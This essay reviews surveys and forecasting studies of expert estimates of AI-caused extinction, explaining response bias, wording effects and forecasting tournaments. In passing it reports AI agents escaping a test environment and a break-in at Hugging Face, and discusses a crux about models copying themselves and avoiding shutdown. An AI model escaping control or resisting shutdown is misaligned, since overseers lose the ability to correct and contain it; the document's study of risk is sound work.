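*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an earlier survey that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run, an outcome labelled "existential catastrophe" in the question.

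That average combines four groups. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave 24 per cent, with a response rate of 65 per cent. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 18 per cent, with a response rate of 49 per cent. The 100 most-cited AI researchers gave 8 per cent, though only 29 of them replied. Members of a Greek AI association gave 6 per cent, with a response rate of 10 per cent. The groups with higher response rates also gave higher estimates. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so the average mainly reflects the views of people who were already interested enough in the subject to travel to a meeting about it.

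The invitation to the most-cited researchers probably made this worse. It said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which gave anyone who thought the topic was silly a reason not to reply. It also said that the survey would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

AI Impacts avoided part of this problem by choosing people for their publications. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two major conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Half the respondents thought it unlikely that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, was broadly correct, while 29 per cent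 thought it likely. Yet about 70 per cent rated the problem in Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives as at least moderately important. Many respondents evidently saw a problem without expecting a sudden jump to superintelligence.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions, again with authors from two conferences. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, but according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a quarter of respondents gave that outcome no chance and 48 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

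In October 2023, Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. ChatGPT had come out since the previous survey. Respondents now expected machines to outperform people much sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the team combined the three versions of the question,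 which 1,489 people had answered, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The Czech site SMARTmania reports much the same figures in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

The table shows how the series developed. In the AI Impacts surveys, human-level AI means "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom required only that machines do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

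| Survey | Invited | Answered | Even odds of human-level AI by | Probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 549 | 170 | 2040–2050 | Mean 18% ("existential catastrophe") |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | Median 5% ("extremely bad") |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 2059 | Median 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 2047 | Median 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
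| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 2042 | Median 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

Researchers who agree that the risk is serious don't necessarily want to slow AI progress. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 per cent since 2023. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, which 72 per cent thought should have higher priority.

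*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The increase from 34 per cent in the earlier survey can't be put down to the Hugging Face attack alone. The events of 2026 may well have changed some minds, but the earlier survey asked about a slower pace for AI as a whole, and the two surveys may have reached different people.

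The AI Impacts survey is also old for this field. Its respondents answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because it finds respondents through conferences where those companies now publish less. It could easily miss researchers like Coxon, who worked on unpublished models.

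### Why the median and the mean differ

In 2023 the median answer to the basic question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers can raise it a lot.

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

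The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 per cent. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 per cent. The three highest answers make up 140 of that total. Real answers are spread just as widely, ranging from 0 to 100 per cent according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reuses the 2023 data.

The median describes the typical researcher better, while the mean is the probability a person should expect to hear from a researcher picked at random. Neither figure is a consensus. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 all reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Many of the researchers saw a much larger or smaller chance, and the question also covered outcomes other than extinction.

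The example also helps explain why the risk appeared to double between 2023 and 2024. If the two researchers who answered 5 per cent had answered 10, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only one point, to 17.3. Because people usually give round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 20, the median stays the same for years and then jumps. In the real surveys, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3. Researchers became somewhat more worried on average, but by far less than the change in the median suggests, and a different mix of respondents might explain part of the increase.

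Opinion can also shift while the median for the worst outcome stays the same. The survey question about long-run effects asks people to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median for "extremely good" fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2023, while the median for "on balance bad" rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The median for "extremely bad", which includes extinction, was 5 per cent both times, so that figure alone does not show that researchers had become less hopeful.

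### How the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes in several ways to see whether small differences in wording affect the answers. The results for 2023 were as follows.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people are unable to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
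| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human-level AI has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

The second result is odd because extinction caused by people losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which includes it, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each of the first three versions, so no single respondent was inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people judge easily imagined events to be more likely. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, so it probably isn't due to chance.

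The fourth question gives a much lower mean, although everyone who answered it also received one of the other three. Its premise is that human-level AI exists, which should if anything make a disaster more likely. But respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, four of which are not catastrophes, so they may have assigned less to the worst one. Some may also have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

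Every version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent, so Grace thinks it safe to say that the typical respondent puts the chance of something like extinction at 5 per cent or more. She is much less sure how much of that is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, and she suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability they gave.

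Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, one group of respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. A separate group, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave even odds by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

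AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may remind them of difficulties that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. Hinton overlooked difficulties of this kind in his radiology forecast.

Researchers' forecasts for even the same milestone vary with how the question is asked. According to AI Impacts' report on the 2022 results, the survey asked some respondents in how many years human-level AI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and their combined answer was 29 years. It asked others for the probability that human-level AI would exist after a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 46 years.

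Surveys like these are therefore weak evidence about the actual year. They are better evidence of change, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical. Between 2016 and 2024 the date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2042, and the date for full automation also came closer. A bias in the wording would affect every round in roughly the same way, so it can't easily explain such a large shift.

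People who say 5 per cent may not mean anything like 5 per cent. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), discussed by Grace, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

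Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1. She also points out that many respondents chose 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and that it is hard to believe they all meant tiny fractions. Both replies are reasonable, but the lightning example may have pulled answers towards very small numbers, just as a percentage box may pull them towards larger ones. The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to what respondents believe, and some respondents may have had no definite belief before being asked.

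### The nine in ten who did not reply

About 90 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and nobody knows what they would have said. In principle, all of them might put the risk below 10 per cent, or all of them might put it at 10 per cent or higher. The share of the whole invited group at or above 10 per cent could therefore lie anywhere between these limits:

lowest possible share = 0.10 × 51% ≈ 5%

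highest possible share = 0.10 × 51% + 90% ≈ 95%

Neither extreme is plausible, because each would require everyone who ignored the email to be on the same side. A more useful approach is to calculate how the result would change if worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others. If those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply, their true share would be about 34 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent among those who replied. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26 per cent. They would have to be more than nine times as likely for the true share to be as low as 10 per cent. If they were only half as likely to reply, it would be 68 per cent.

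Differences of that size can occur. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most worried group was more than six times as likely to reply as the least worried group. But those people knew what the survey was about, and many had attended conferences on the subject. Grace's team tries to prevent such differences by keeping its invitation vague, and it has several checks on whether this works. Most come from the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent.

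Few people left the survey when they saw questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the last page. About 15 per cent of those who looked at any questions left without answering one. People can see only three pages before they have to answer a question, and extinction first appears on the third. Grace thinks many of those who left without answering did so before reaching that page.

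Some researchers may recognise AI Impacts and know that its staff worry about AI. In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, using Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts or none. The response rate to the first emails was 8 to 9 per cent for every version. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other things to get more replies.

The team also looked up non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. They made up about a tenth of the group, so their lower response rate had little effect on the overall results. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. If they had replied at the average rate, the survey's estimate of risk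 would probably have been higher.

The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asks how much thought respondents have given to the social effects of machines smarter than people, and only about 10 per cent said it was a particular interest. Grace's team looked separately at those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of extinction, but their median estimate of the risk was also 5 per cent.

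This makes it hard to argue that a small group of committed activists produced the result. It also exposes a weakness in the survey, because the median was the same among people who said they had barely considered the question. For some of them, 5 per cent may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers, so the worry doesn't seem to disappear with more thought.

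The checks support the claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but they don't establish that a majority do. The 2024 figure is 51 per cent, so the true share would be below half if researchers who hold this view were even slightly more willing to reply than others.

### Why experts disagree

AI Impacts reports the estimates people give, but says less about their reasons. Severin Field investigated those reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He asked 111 AI experts which ideas from safety research they knew, which common objections they agreed with and how they responded to particular arguments.

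The experts' answers divided them into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The second group considered safety research more important. The groups disagreed less about whether the subject deserves attention, since 78 per cent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea that most goals make power and self-preservation useful, which is the third step in the argument for extinction. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

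Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better. That would help if people are unworried because they don't know the argument. But being unworried could also be why they don't know it, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to read about it. Researchers may also know the idea without knowing the term "instrumental convergence", for instance from Russell's example of the robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. And familiarity doesn't guarantee agreement, since LeCun has debated instrumental convergence with Russell and still rejects the argument.

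An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the argument to a random half of a group of experts and then asking all of them for their probabilities. Field's survey took only one measurement, and its 111 participants are too few to show how large each cluster is across AI research. It does suggest that when one researcher gives 1 per cent and another gives 20 per cent, one of them may never have come across the argument, rather than both having weighed it and reached different conclusions.

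### How 3 per cent and 51 per cent can both be right

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict AI Impacts' findings. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked in an open question what worried them most. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, has criticised regulation aimed at "a future fantasy", so each of these surveys comes from people with a known position in the debate.

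Grace prefers her own method. She notes that only 4 per cent of those invited replied to the other survey and that its published account doesn't mention any attempt to measure the resulting bias. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of the whole group with existential risk as its main concern could in principle be anything from about 0.1 to 96 per cent, though the extremes are again absurd. The 3 per cent figure is probably low simply because the question allowed people to name only their greatest worry.

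AI Impacts' own respondents show the same pattern when given a list of possible concerns. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent said that the spread of false information through AI over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77 per cent said so about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about disinformation, because it is already happening.

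For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of them, and 21.6 per cent picked dangerous capabilities. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. No single risk was the experts' main concern, although they rated many as serious.

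The two results are compatible, but they are still somewhat surprising together. People who really believed their aircraft had a 10 per cent chance of crashing would name that as their main worry about the flight. If half of AI researchers hold a comparable belief about humanity, more than 3 per cent might be expected to mention it unprompted. Some probably think the danger is too far off to worry about yet, and others may be thinking of disempowerment and find it less terrible than death. It also seems likely that many don't hold their own estimate very firmly, and that although they give it when asked, it has little effect on what they worry about from day to day.

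The same researcher can also expect AI to do more good than harm. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Other polls give much higher probabilities because they ask people who have already chosen to work on the problem or to attend an event about it. In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median p(doom) was 25 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of about 50 per cent among the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI, before the discussion began. The question was nearly the same as the one for which AI researchers had given 5 per cent in 2023, although it also asked people to assume that AI development went ahead "unimpeded". People who expect a catastrophe are also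 more likely to attend such an event. Both groups are worth listening to, but neither represents the field as a whole.

Small polls are also more subject to chance. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* polled 50 Nordic researchers. Even if a newspaper picks 50 people at random and all of them reply, a result near 50 per cent could easily be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction. For a poll of 1,489 people, the same margin is about 2.5 points. But a larger sample does not correct for any difference between the people who reply and those who don't.

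Surveying language models instead of people, as some studies have done, doesn't solve the problem either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title matches the researchers' median for 2024. But the models learned from human writing, including a great deal of discussion of these surveys, so the match is hardly independent evidence.

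The most important gap in the surveys is still the staff of the leading AI companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, has interviewed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and SMARTmania reports that it had published 12 of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this figure absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through personal contacts, that most who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that too many come from safety teams. A representative survey would need complete staff lists, which only the companies have.

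## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates show

Researchers who answer surveys don't have to defend their estimates and get no reward for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on this in three studies of AI risk. The first was a tournament with prizes, the second a two-month debate between people chosen because they disagreed, and the third is a panel whose members answer new questions in each round. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, helped design the first two.

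### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone could argue again and change their forecasts.

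Forecasting tournaments normally pay forecasters once the outcome is known. That can't work for extinction, because nobody who predicted it correctly could collect, and 2100 is too far away in any case. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction.

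There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-term forecasts. But the method rewards agreement with other people, so if everyone shares a mistake, the person who best predicts that mistake gets the highest score.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

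| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. The experts' figure is lower than the 5 per cent median in the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, but those surveys also counted permanent disempowerment and set no end date.

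The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a higher chance than AI of causing a catastrophe by 2100, 4 per cent against 2.13. But they gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction, 0.38 per cent against 0.074. Taken at face value, these medians mean that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. Participants who thought extinction unlikely argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI might not need to hunt anyone down, because it could use up resources that people depend on or change the environment until they couldn't live in it.

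The organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters evidently thought a risk well below 1 per cent could still deserve more money than it was getting.

### Why months of argument changed so few minds

The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but hardly any of them changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suggest that people seek support for their existing beliefs when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future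 but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated other participants' long-term forecasts.

The second finding is hard to explain unless these people had misjudged their colleagues. The first has a simpler explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The format may have been part of the problem. Several participants described their experience in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One, who had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for feedback, by then having forgotten the details. Another said they had never seen a discussion in written comments change anyone's mind on a subject this complicated. About half of the experts dropped out,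 compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so in many arguments one side probably left before the end.

The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This suggests that the participants disagreed partly about how fragile the world is in general, and discussing neural networks would do little to resolve that.

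Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the AI experts, the top fifth at this task gave a median of 0.24 per cent by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for the whole group. That top fifth was only five people, so these figures don't show that the lower estimate is right. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat experts at predicting others' forecasts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasting with one another.

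### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

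| What AI systems achieved | AI experts and other domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In 2022 the median expert expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. A study by Jacob Steinhardt, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, tracked forecasts of such tests from 2021 to 2023 and found the same tendency to underestimate progress. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had corrected much of this bias, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

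Some of the experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI may come from a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, though they may well have understood AI better too. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was almost twice as high as the superforecasters'.

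Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the present trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events, which did not happen. A rule that predicts no change would also be right about human extinction until extinction occurred.

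The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. So the participants' records in the tournament give no good reason to prefer either the 3 per cent or the 0.38 per cent estimate.

The superforecasters' errors about AI still matter, because people who expect slow progress have less reason to expect danger soon. A survey after the tournament shows roughly how much. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the experts. Even if the superforecasters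 were wrong about the technology, their estimate would still be a sixth of the experts'.

### A debate between people chosen to disagree

Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction risk before the tournament, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably not enough to absorb them. The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023, partly to test this explanation. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

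Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 participants for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasons well. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this second group.

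The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise what the other believed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or almost no economy. A future in which AI ruled over a large and comfortable human population would not count.

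| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

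Both sides could summarise each other's views well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 80 had not. Someone could still argue that the wrong people took part. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

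The medians of 20 and 0.12 per cent don't measure how common either view is, because the organisers selected participants for their views. The useful results are about what would change the participants' minds.

### Measuring what would change someone's mind

The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250. To compare them, the organisers asked each participant how likely a "yes" was and how they would estimate the risk after a "yes" or a "no".

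Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. She sees a 20 per cent chance of some good news by 2030. If it comes, she will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7. The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out at her present 25 per cent, or she would already have a reason to change her mind. A simple way to measure the value of the question is the change she can expect on average:

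0.2 × (25 − 6.2) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 25) = 3.8 + 3.8 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The study used a different formula for its scores, but it also weighted each change of mind by how likely it was. On its scale, a question like this one is worth roughly 5 to 10 per cent as much as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half the people in each group had at least one question this informative.

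This scoring method distinguishes dramatic questions from useful ones. One of the best questions was whether METR, the testing organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, or a similar body would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, a "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But the sceptics gave a "yes" only a 1 per cent chance, so by the simple measure above they expected the answer to change their estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group thought a "yes" was much more likely than the sceptics did, so a "no" would reassure them.

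The organisers also scored each question by how far its answer would bring the two sides together. The METR question did best among those they examined closely, but its answer would still be expected to narrow the gap in a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, leaving about 95 per cent of the disagreement.

Karger mentions a second strong crux for the concerned group, whether two major powers would formally declare war and fight for at least a year. Such a war might drive governments to build AI faster and with less care. The questions that mattered most to this group were generally about alignment and alignment research. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot from knowing whether people they trusted had changed their minds. Near-term economic effects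 and many measures of what AI can do were weak cruxes, though they take up much of the public argument.

All these questions run until 2030, and before then they can resolve "yes" but not "no". The break-in at Hugging Face is most relevant to the METR question, and it is the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But a "yes" requires an independent body to conclude that models can copy themselves, gather resources and escape shutdown, and one break-in doesn't establish all of that.

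### What lay behind the remaining gap

Despite their different headline estimates, the two sides largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

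When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and also counted other terrible outcomes, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, the median forecasts were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The word "sceptic" is a little misleading, since many of these people take the danger seriously but expect it much later. Nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, so these two figures are some evidence of the participants' outlook but very weak evidence of what will happen.

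Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group said 32 per cent and the sceptics 1 per cent, so the dispute is not mainly about whether a few people would survive. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust an argument with several steps. The case for extinction is such an argument, and no obvious experiment would show how much trust it deserves.

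### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's third study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Panel members answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

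| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's conditional forecasts, so an overall figure also depends on how likely each kind of progress is. Leaving out anything in between, someone who thinks rapid progress 80 per cent likely would arrive at

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent

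and someone who thinks it 20 per cent likely would arrive at

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent

These two people agree on how dangerous each world would be, but their overall estimates differ by more than a factor of two because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Debating whether AI systems seek power would not resolve this difference, since they already agree on that question.

The speed of AI progress can't account for the whole dispute. In these forecasts it changes the risk by 2100 by a factor of five at most, while the two sides of the 2023 debate ended with estimates more than 150 times apart. Speed therefore explains the ordinary spread of opinion among experts better than it explains the gap between the most and least worried people. In the panel's written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time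 to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Superforecasters do expect smaller disasters from AI. Their median forecast was a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert and 35 per cent for the public. Superforecasters therefore do not give low numbers to every question about AI, and their doubts seem to concern events on the scale of extinction.

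Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because if progress by 2030 is slow, nobody will know whether the forecast for rapid progress was good. They also depend on a clear account of what counts as slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which first presented the panel, misdescribed a question about these scenarios that asked members to predict other people's judgements. The institute corrected the report after a blogger called titotal explained the error. The ninth round closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

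### What no score can settle

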